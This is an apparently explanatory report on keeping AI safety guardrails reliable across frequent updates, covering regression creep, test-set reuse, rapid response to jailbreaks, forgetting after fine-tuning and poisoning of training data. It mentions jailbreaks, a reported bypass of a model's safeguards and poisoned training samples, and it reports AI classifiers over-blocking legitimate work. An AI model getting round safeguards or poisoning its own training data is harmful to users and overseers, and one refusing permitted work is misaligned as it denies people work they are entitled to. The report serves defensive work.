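Small losses showed little sign of adding up at Sangfor. On the first threat, classical Chinese, Ming and colleagues report scores of 96.65, 96.11, 95.56, 95.23, 96.41 and 96.24 for versions 1 to 6. The score fell three times in a row before version 5 recovered most of the loss, partly by luck. When SESG first trained version 5, the score fell again, to 93.76, and the scores on the other three earlier threats dropped by 1.6 to 2 points. The corrective stage recovered most of these losses, but SESG ran it only because the score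 on the new threat, role-play, was 1.5 points below the required 95. If role-play had reached 95, SESG would have followed its rule and deployed the version with all four losses.

The losses probably stayed small because SESG retrains on all its old data every time. However, six rounds are too few to rule out a slow decline, and changes of half a point may be noise.

### Approval policies for medical software

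The most detailed study of small losses adding up across software updates comes from medicine, where statisticians call the problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one, approved drugs can gradually become less effective. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) argues that the risk is greater for diagnostic software because companies can update it so easily. The final version appeared in *Biometrics* in 2021, but the figures below come from the 2019 preprint.

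The team treats approval as a sequence of hypothesis tests. At each time step, a company proposes a new version of its software. The policy assumes that the version is unacceptable until data from new patients provide enough evidence against that assumption. Two scores matter: sensitivity, the share of ill people the software detects (1 minus the miss rate), and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears (1 minus the false positive rate). A new version is acceptable compared with an old one if

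new score ≥ old score − margin, on both measures, and new score > old score on at least one.

The margin in the simulations is 5 points. Requiring an improvement on one measure doesn't prevent creep. Suppose the software starts with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. An update lowers sensitivity to 76% and raises specificity to 81%, which is acceptable. The next update raises sensitivity to 77% and lowers specificity to 77%, which is also acceptable compared with the version before it. The software is now 3 points worse on both measures than it was originally.

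Feng and colleagues therefore define a bad approval as a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, not just the last one. The second update in the example is a bad approval because it is worse than the original on both measures. They also define a benchmark as an approved version that tested as at least as good as the previous benchmark on both measures and better on at least one. A bad benchmark is a version that the tests mislabelled as a benchmark.

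The team compared six policies in simulations, with 50 runs of each. The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the company retrained its model on a growing dataset.

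| Policy | Worsening proposals, final % | Rising and falling proposals, final % | Growing dataset, average % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1 | 92.2 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 |
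| Limit bad approvals relative to benchmarks | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 |

The first simulation shows clear creep. The policy that compared each proposal with the last approved version let through about nine updates, and sensitivity ended 7.3 points below that of the unchanged first version. This drop exceeds the 5-point margin and means the software missed about a third more people who were ill. Sensitivity fell by only about one point under the two policies in the bottom rows, which Feng and colleagues designed to control bad approvals.

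The paper's summary says creep "regularly occurred" under policies without error guarantees, but the team built the first simulation to produce creep. In the second, comparing with the last approved version gave the best result, and in the third it did slightly better than the controlled policies. The simulations are good evidence that a reasonable-looking policy can allow creep, but they can't show how often real companies propose slightly worse versions. *Rejoinder to Discussions on "Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software"* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) makes the more modest claim that policies which "appear to be harmless" may allow creep.

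The controlled policies also approve good versions more slowly. In a fourth simulation, where every proposal was 4 points better than the approved version, they averaged about 75.5% sensitivity over the whole period, compared with 77.1% for the policy that used the last approved version.

### Gate-keeping and an error budget

Both controlled policies use gate-keeping, which works as follows:

1. Test the candidate against the oldest approved version.
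2. If it passes, test it against the next oldest, and continue to the newest.
3. Stop at the first failure. Approve the candidate only if it passes every test.

Gate-keeping doesn't need the stricter threshold for each test that running many tests normally requires. A bad candidate has to pass the first comparison in which it is truly unacceptable. If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of that is at most 5%, and adding later tests can't increase it.

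If the tests make no errors, an approved version cannot be more than 5 points below the best earlier version on either measure. Under SESG's rule, by contrast, a guardrail can lose 5 points at every release. SESG could fix this without rerunning old versions by recording the best score so far on each threat's test set and comparing new versions with that score. But the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, so this rule would block some good versions.

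Gate-keeping limits the errors for one candidate. To limit them over many candidates, the policies use alpha-investing, where alpha is the chance of wrongly approving an unacceptable version:

1. The policy starts with an error budget, which was 0.2 in the simulations.
2. It spends part of the budget on each candidate. Spending more makes it easier for the candidate to pass.
3. It gets the amount back when the candidate's tests drop out of a moving window, which was 15 time steps long.

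If four candidates each use 0.05 of the budget, none is left and a fifth has to wait. The expected number of bad approvals in any window therefore stays at or below 0.2. For a guardrail with weekly releases, this would allow up to about 0.7 bad approvals a year.

The second controlled policy also adds to the budget when a version becomes a benchmark. After one new benchmark, the total spending in the window can rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The policy limits the ratio

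expected bad approvals ÷ (1 + expected new benchmarks)

and a matching ratio for bad benchmarks. A company that keeps making real improvements can then release more often. Feng and colleagues divide by benchmarks because a company could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

Neither policy can prevent errors from accumulating forever, because the budget refills. With an endless window, the budget would never refill, and eventually almost none would be left for new candidates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle the updates in between. A guardrail that changes every week would probably need such reviews more often.

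### When the population changes

The guarantees hold only if new patients resemble earlier ones. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. The policy that limits bad approvals still worked when scores changed over time but the better version stayed better. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, the policy approved versions that were ahead only temporarily and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the first version unchanged. A guardrail could have the same problem if attackers switch techniques often, because the version that did best against last month's attacks may no longer be the best.

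Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a policy for changing populations. It runs several approval strategies in parallel, from very cautious to very permissive, and combines their choices. Each strategy's weight depends on how its approved models perform on the newest data:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−*λ* × loss)

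Here *λ* controls how quickly the policy learns, and was about 1.6 in the simulations. At that value, if one strategy's loss is 0.2 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other shrinks by 27% at each step and falls to 4% of its starting value after ten steps.

The software can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. A guardrail could similarly pass a request to a person or a slower classifier. If the population doesn't change too abruptly, the policy's average loss is guaranteed not to exceed this penalty plus a margin. In four simulations, the version with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy, even though that strategy differed between simulations.

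This guarantee is weaker than a limit on bad approvals because it covers only the average loss over the whole period, so individual releases can still be bad. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss from declining, so the average loss was guaranteed to be at most 1.6 times the loss from declining. A limit on the average may be acceptable for insults, but it offers little reassurance for biological weapons. The policy also needs correct labels for a representative sample at every step, which is hard to get when attacks are rare.

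### Fixed and rolling references

Comparing each proposal with the last approved version (a rolling reference) failed in Feng and colleagues' first simulation, where proposals kept getting slightly worse. In the second simulation, the initial version was so weak that nearly every proposal beat it. The policy that used it as a fixed reference approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than the version they replaced.

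Drift can weaken even a good reference. Feng trained a model to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews from January 2008 and left it unchanged for ten years. Its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. By the end, a new model with an error of 1.10 stars would have passed a comparison with this reference, even if the model in use had an error of 0.90.

A benchmark version is a useful compromise because the developer replaces it only when a new version has proved better, so the standard can rise with real improvements without being lowered by small losses. The developer still has to run the benchmark version on recent data to check that drift hasn't weakened it.

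For guardrails, the choice of reference version can also depend on the age of the attacks. Old jailbreaks stay in circulation, so a fixed reference for those remains relevant for years. Recent attacks need a recent reference, because an old version may never have learned to detect them.

### Reusing one test set

Creep is a real decline that the gate doesn't catch. Reusing a test set can create an apparent improvement where there is none. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a guardrail, each with a true miss rate of 2%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 harmful prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is

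√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be roughly 1.2%, about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. A developer who releases that version and reports its score will think misses have fallen by 40%, but the miss rate on fresh prompts will still be about 2%.

Real versions of the same guardrail tend to miss the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller. If the correlation between their results is 0.75, the best score will be about 1.6%.

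The error can grow if the developer uses each result to decide what to try next. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. After each change, the developer learned only whether it had passed a test with a 10% error rate, and kept making changes in whichever direction had passed.

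The gate approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The simulated developer was exploiting the test and the test set was tiny, so this is close to a worst case. But it shows that hiding the scores isn't enough to prevent the problem, because a developer can learn something about the test set from "pass" and "fail" alone.

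### Ways to protect a test set

The simplest remedy is to use fresh prompts for every release, but this requires a lot of labelling. The paired comparison described earlier takes about 1,240 harmful prompts per release for a one-point margin, which for weekly releases means labelling about 65,000 new harmful prompts a year.

Other methods make it safer to reuse the same prompts:

- Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, put a program between the developer and the test set. If the training and test scores are close, the program returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the test score with some random noise added.
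- Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear amount. Small lucky gains therefore tell competitors nothing.
- Renggli and colleagues (2019) built *ease.ml/ci*, a system for testing each new version of a model. The developer states the condition for passing, the required reliability and the number of versions to test. The system calculates how many labelled examples this takes and asks for a new test set when the old one has served its planned number of tests.

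All three methods can need very large test sets. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for this kind of calculation, shows why. To be 95% sure that none of *k* measured miss rates is more than one percentage point too low, the developer needs

*n* = ln(*k* ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²)

The bound is about 15,000 prompts for one version and 30,000 for 20 versions chosen in advance. If the developer chooses each version after learning whether the last one passed, there are about a million possible sequences of results and versions, and the bound rises to about 84,000 prompts. These worst-case figures hold for any miss rate, and a test of rare misses would need fewer prompts.

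Feng and colleagues' 2022 methods are meant for smaller test sets. The developer learns only whether a version passed, and the methods divide an error budget among all the tests that might follow. A plain Bonferroni correction is extremely strict here because 15 rounds of pass or fail allow 32,767 possible tests, so a 10% budget leaves about 0.0003% for each.

The team relaxes this in three ways. In the first, when a version passes, its share of the budget goes to later tests. The second also accounts for successive versions making similar errors. In the third, the developer writes an update plan in advance, and the test becomes easier the closer each real version is to the planned one.

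In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, most of which were real improvements, the Bonferroni correction approved an average of two updates, while the three methods approved 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The third ended with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Bonferroni. The methods ranked in the same order on hospital data used to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure. In the team's worst-case simulation, all of them kept the chance of approving a worse model to 10%.

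The main drawback of a pass-or-fail result for guardrail developers is that they can't look at the failures. In the earlier Polish-prompt example, a developer found the regression by reading the new misses, which that kind of result would have hidden. Developers can instead read failures in the discovery pool and keep a separate set for the gate, which reports only pass or fail.

### Whether reuse matters in practice

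The best argument against worrying about reusing test sets comes from image classification, where researchers had tested models on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. But the models' ranking barely changed, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of reuse had done little damage.

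This result is reassuring for a developer who only compares versions on a reused test set. Versions of a guardrail are probably at least as similar to each other as different image models are, and most developers aren't trying to exploit the test. But guardrail tests are often much smaller. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, while Sangfor's gambling set has 756 messages, so chance has more influence on which version looks best. The result also doesn't justify absolute bars, because a small change in how researchers collected images lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. A guardrail that passes a 95% bar on its old test could easily fall below it on new attacks.

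The result doesn't apply when developers train on the failures. Image researchers used test scores to choose between models, but they kept the test images out of the training data. If a guardrail developer adds each version's misses to the next version's training data, the test soon measures mostly whether the guardrail has memorized its past failures. A larger test set doesn't solve this, because the developer will train on those failures too.

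### Approving updates in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar choice between safety and speed. *Global Regulatory Frameworks* and other reviews trace the current US approach to 2019, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then, the agency had approved only "locked" algorithms, which couldn't change after approval. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* points out that if regulators let software keep learning, patients may face risks that develop after approval, but if they insist on locked versions, patients miss out on improvements.

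In 2019, the FDA proposed approving some changes before a company makes them. The company would submit two documents, according to Feng and colleagues' study of approval policies. One lists the changes it expects to make, and the other explains how it will check that the software remains safe and effective. After approval, the company can make those changes without asking again. If it changes what the software is for, the approval process starts again, according to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

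The agency now calls this a predetermined change control plan. In draft guidance, FDA explains that it reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, so the company doesn't have to file a new application for every planned change. Scilife, which sells compliance software, reports that many of the 2019 ideas have since become guidance and law.

Advance approval doesn't prevent creep by itself. The 2019 proposal didn't specify how a company should test its updates, which is why Feng and colleagues studied different policies. A company could follow an approved plan and its product could still get steadily worse if the plan compared each version only with the previous one.

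A guardrail developer could adopt the same idea voluntarily. The plan might allow new attack data and small threshold changes without further review, but require approval for a new category of harm. To control creep, it would need to limit both the loss in each release and the total loss relative to the best earlier version. It would also need to set an expiry date and a limit on how often the developer may reuse each test set.

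## Whether faster retraining makes a guardrail safer

Retraining a guardrail faster prevents harm if three things are true:

1. Attacks spread after someone discovers them, so much of the harm is still to come.
2. A shorter response leaves attackers with fewer successful uses.
3. The update does less harm than it prevents.

For popular jailbreaks on a chat service, all three will often hold. But faster retraining helps little when a single successful attack would be a disaster or when nobody notices the attack. A rushed release can also break something else.

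### How quickly attacks spread

Peng and colleagues point out that attackers have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, so developers should expect to make repairs. It is less clear how quickly other people copy a successful attack. Piet and colleagues describe jailbreaks going "viral" in 2023, when a few wordings came to dominate their daily samples. But they simulated these samples from votes on JailbreakChat, assuming that people would mostly find the popular jailbreaks. The votes show that some jailbreaks became popular quickly, but not how many people used them.

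How much a faster fix helps depends on how an attack spreads. Suppose two attacks would each succeed 700 times in 14 days if the guardrail weren't fixed. One succeeds 50 times a day, while the other's daily successes double every two days. The table shows how many times each succeeds before a fix arrives.

| Fix arrives after | Steady attack | Growing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 700 | 700 |
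| 7 days | 350 | 57 |
| 1 day | 50 | 2 |

Cutting the response time from seven days to one prevents 300 successes with the steady attack but only 55 with the growing one. If attacks start small and spread, responding within a week brings most of the benefit of responding within a day. Even a one-day response comes too late if the people who find an attack use it heavily at once and then move on.

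### When a fast response is not enough

Peng and colleagues, who proposed rapid response, say that relying on it alone may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can directly cause great damage. It works better when each failure does little harm, because the developer can fix the guardrail before the harm adds up.

Whether faster retraining makes a guardrail safer depends largely on how many answers an attacker needs. Retraining may cut off someone who needs weeks of help from a jailbroken model, but someone who needs one recipe will already have it. The developer may also get a warning if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before they use it for anything dangerous.

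Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 and narrowed the block later, rather than relying on rapid response. Its stated reason was that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". With this approach, slow retraining keeps harmless users blocked for longer but doesn't give attackers more time.

Faster retraining also helps little against an attack that nobody notices. An attacker has until the developer both notices the attack and fixes it. If an attack goes unnoticed for 30 days, cutting the response from 14 days to 1 reduces the total from 44 days to 31, or by about 30%. Peng and colleagues start their experiments after the developer has seen a successful example, and they assume that a later review can recognise harmful answers. Sangfor's 16 hours likewise start when someone begins confirming a failure. Peng and colleagues say monitoring works best if most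 people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of attackers, so they recommend encouraging people to report jailbreaks privately and paying them for reports.

Amazon's researchers reported the technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody outside its developer could use the model during the 19-day suspension, so a slower fix gave attackers no extra opportunities. It also left time for an outside check. The Miami Herald reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested and approved the new safeguards before the government lifted its export controls. However, the suspension also left legitimate users without the model.

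A fix also has to last. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer responds may design attacks to exploit that response. If attackers bypass each fix within a day, responding faster shortens the time each attack works but also means more releases, each of which could go wrong.

### A model of fast and slow releases

A simple model can show when speed is worth the risk. All its numbers are invented. Each year brings 24 new attacks, and the developer releases one new version to fix each of them:

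failures per year = 24 × (*a* × *T* + *q* × *r* × *d*)

- *a* is the number of harmful requests that get through each day until the fix, here 50.
- *T* is the response time in days.
- *q* is the chance that a release carries an unnoticed regression.
- *r* is the number of extra failures a day that a regression causes, here 500.
- *d* is the number of days before someone notices the regression and corrects it, here 10.

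Suppose a careful release takes 14 days and has a 2% chance of introducing a regression, while a fast one takes one day and has a 10% chance.

| | 14-day response | 1-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from attacks not yet fixed | 16,800 | 1,200 |
| Failures from regressions | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| Total per year | 19,200 | 13,200 |

The fast response is better by 6,000 failures a year, although ten of every eleven failures that remain come from the developer's own updates. It stops being better when its chance of a regression exceeds

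*q* (slow) + *a* × (difference in response time) ÷ (*r* × *d*) = 2% + 50 × 13 ÷ 5,000 = 15%

This break-even point depends heavily on how soon the developer notices a regression.

| Days to notice and correct a regression | Failures with 14-day response | Failures with 1-day response | Break-even chance of a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,280 | 3,600 | 67% |
| 4 | 17,760 | 6,000 | 34.5% |
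| 10 | 19,200 | 13,200 | 15% |
| 20 | 21,600 | 25,200 | 8.5% |
| 30 | 24,000 | 37,200 | 6.3% |

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI changed the prompt of an AI reviewer in Codex, its coding tool, and the reviewer began blocking legitimate work. OpenAI reversed the change four days later, on 13 July. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI's release notes for both dates. Users notice this kind of fault because it interrupts them, but a guardrail that misses more attacks may go uncorrected for much longer.

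Noticing new attacks sooner doesn't move the break-even point, because it prevents the same number of failures under both policies. But each day of earlier notice still prevents 1,200 failures a year, as many as cutting a day from the response time, and the developer doesn't have to rush a release.

### What counts as a failure

The model counts all failures equally, but a rise in missed attacks can be much easier to detect than an equal rise in false blocks. On the earlier service with 10 million requests a day, 500 extra misses would mean that the guardrail missed more than half of all attacks, which even a small test should catch. An extra 500 false blocks would be hard to notice because they would raise the false-block rate only from 0.1% to 0.105%.

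A more realistic regression might double the false-block rate, which would block another 10,000 harmless requests a day. The break-even point then depends on how many false blocks the developer considers as bad as one missed attack:

| False blocks considered as bad as one missed attack | Break-even chance of a regression |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 100 | 67% |

A developer might reasonably choose 100 or more for attacks that could do serious damage, and a faster release would then nearly always be better. The two kinds of error may be about equally bad when the guardrail is blocking insults, so a rushed release would be hard to justify.

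Small regressions can also be worse than large ones if nobody notices them. Doubling the miss rate from 2% to 4% adds only 20 misses a day on this service. If the fault persists through later releases for a year, it causes 7,300 misses, more than the 5,000 failures from the model's ten-day regression. The break-even point falls to about 11%.

### A quick rule before a careful release

The developer doesn't have to choose between the two policies. A narrow rule against the known attack could go live within a day, while the retrained guardrail goes through its full checks. Suppose the rule stops 80% of the attack's uses and causes no regressions, and the retrained version arrives after 14 days. Each attack then succeeds 50 times on the first day and 10 times on each of the next 13 days:

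24 × (50 + 13 × 10) + 2,400 = 6,720 failures per year

This is about half the total for retraining within a day. Even a rule that stopped only 40% of uses would do slightly better than fast retraining. Text patterns become much less effective when attackers reword a prompt, so 80% may be optimistic. A badly written rule would also block harmless requests.

A fix that doesn't change the weights is also useful when there is little data to train on. Kim and colleagues argue that repeated retraining is often impractical when failures are rare and the developer learns of them only through occasional user reports.

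### How often releases go wrong

Whether a faster release is riskier depends on how the developer saves time. Sangfor saves much of the time by having language models write and check the training examples, and it still tests each version before release. A test takes only minutes to run, but shadow runs and staged rollouts take longer because they depend on live traffic. Anthropic's team ran its exchange classifier in shadow for about a month. A developer who releases within a day has to give up most of a shadow run that long.

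The outages at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike show that companies may skip checks on protective updates when speed seems essential. But this evidence comes from other kinds of software, and two well-known failures can't show how often fast updates go wrong.

Ming and colleagues don't report the chance that a Sangfor release carries an unnoticed regression, but their results can be used to estimate it very roughly. One of the six released versions scored 4 points lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. If that counts as a regression, the rate is one in six, or 17%, but with so few releases the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 64%. The drop may also partly be noise from retraining. In two of the six rounds, the first version failed the gate and needed correction, but those failures don't measure how often a bad version passes.

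A single developer can't easily learn from experience how often its releases introduce regressions. Distinguishing a 10% chance per release from a 15% chance with the usual 80% power would take about 250 releases, or more than ten years at 24 a year. It is more practical to notice regressions sooner, for example by running known attacks and harmless look-alikes through the live system every day.

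### False blocks after real updates

Most of the evidence from deployment is companies' statements about their own classifiers. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the report from Amazon's researchers blocked harmless coding requests more often. Earlier in June, after complaints about Fable 5's safeguards on AI model development, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives "as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats".

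But repeated updates don't have to make a guardrail steadily stricter. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said in 2025 that false positives from its classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers, and by half since it released Claude Opus 4 that May. The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, which took several weeks, reduced fallbacks by about 85%.

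These cases suggest that an emergency fix may block too much and that the developer can correct this later with more careful work. They don't show that speed caused the extra blocks, because the June fix was meant to tighten a safeguard and the August update to loosen one. Anthropic also didn't publish miss rates with these figures, so some of the reductions may have come from letting more harmful requests through.

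Experiments give a clearer idea of the cause. All five of Peng and colleagues' methods increased refusals of harmless requests, although fine-tuning increased them only slightly. In Ming and colleagues' gambling experiment, reversing the mix of examples raised false blocks about fivefold. Training data can therefore matter a great deal even when developers retrain at the same speed.

The over-blocking that Yang and colleagues found may be much more severe than their scores suggest. They updated guardrails on ten kinds of jailbreak, starting afresh for each kind, and then tested them on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. Updating all the weights gave an F1 score of 80.0 or 80.1 every time. A guardrail that blocked all 954 prompts would have a similar F1, 80.3 on the unsafe class, because its precision would be 67% (640 ÷ 954) and its recall 100%.

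The updated versions may therefore have been blocking almost everything. The updates contained only attacks, which could explain this, but the paper gives no false-block rate to confirm or rule it out. Versions that updated only an adapter scored about 85, so they probably kept some ability to tell attacks from harmless examples.

### Forgetting in experiments

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested whether training guardrails on harmless data undoes their earlier training. They fine-tuned three guardrails on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, training only adapters and making three passes through the data. To measure the effect, they gave each guardrail 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that indicate a refusal.

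Refusals by IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 85% (17 prompts) to zero. Refusals by WildGuard, an open guardrail with 7 billion parameters, fell from 35% to 5%. Judging by its internal activations, Llama Guard 3 was less severely affected. Its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts, though less clearly than before.

Much of the damage came from the training data, which consisted of general instruction-following examples. A developer fixing a missed attack would instead train on requests with correct verdicts. The keyword search is also a crude measure, as WildGuard's starting score of only 35% suggests. After training, Granite Guardian's outputs were neither refusals nor harmful answers, so a simple check that every output is a valid verdict would have stopped its release. The experiment is still a useful warning to anyone who adapts a guardrail to a new business by training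 it only on that business's ordinary documents. It also shows that adapters alone don't prevent forgetting.

Hossain and colleagues propose a remedy that adds a penalty during training:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × penalty

The method finds the directions in which the original guardrail's activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. The penalty increases when training shifts the activations along those directions, and some directions count more than others. When learning the new task conflicts with preserving the old distinction, the method strengthens the penalty by increasing *λ*. After training with this method, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts, and the attack success rate against WildGuard fell to 3.6%, below its original level.

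Sangfor's simpler remedy is to retrain on the data kept from all earlier rounds, and its scores on old threats stayed high for six rounds. This is stronger evidence for ordinary updates because it comes from a guardrail in live use and from data with correct verdicts.

### Keeping planted examples out of the training data

A guardrail that learns from user traffic can also learn from examples that someone has planted. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that planted samples can badly distort such a classifier even at a share of about 1%. Frequent retraining increases this danger if it leaves less time to inspect the data.

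One safeguard is to limit how much any one source contributes. The limit should also cover any variants generated from that source's examples. Otherwise, one reported example with 1,000 variants would make up a quarter of a 4,000-example batch. If anyone can open several accounts, a limit on each verified customer is safer than a limit on each account.

Provenance records let developers undo the damage. Each training example needs a record of its source, the date, the person who confirmed it and, for generated text, the original example and the model that wrote the variant. If a source later proves untrustworthy, the developer can remove everything derived from it and retrain. This works best when training starts from the base model, as it does at Sangfor.

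Whoever proposes an update shouldn't be able to approve it. Uber already requires a second person, and the same rule should apply to an automated system. A system that chooses the training data shouldn't be able to change the release gate or the held-out tests. The approver should see the changes to the training data as well as the scores. Some of the test examples should come from staff or trusted red-teamers, so that a person who plants examples in the traffic can't also influence the test.

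People also need to check the examples. Ming and colleagues require human confirmation of the real examples at the start of each round because they believe it makes the system "hard to poison". The developer should also sample the generated examples. If 1% of a large batch is bad, a reviewer who reads 300 random examples has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad example. At 30 seconds each, this takes two and a half hours. The reviewer may not recognise every bad example, so the developer still needs the limits on sources.

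Such checks add few failures even when speed matters. Sangfor's human confirmation takes about two hours per round. In the model with 24 attacks a year and 50 harmful requests getting through each day, a two-hour delay adds about 100 failures a year, less than 1% of the total for the one-day response.
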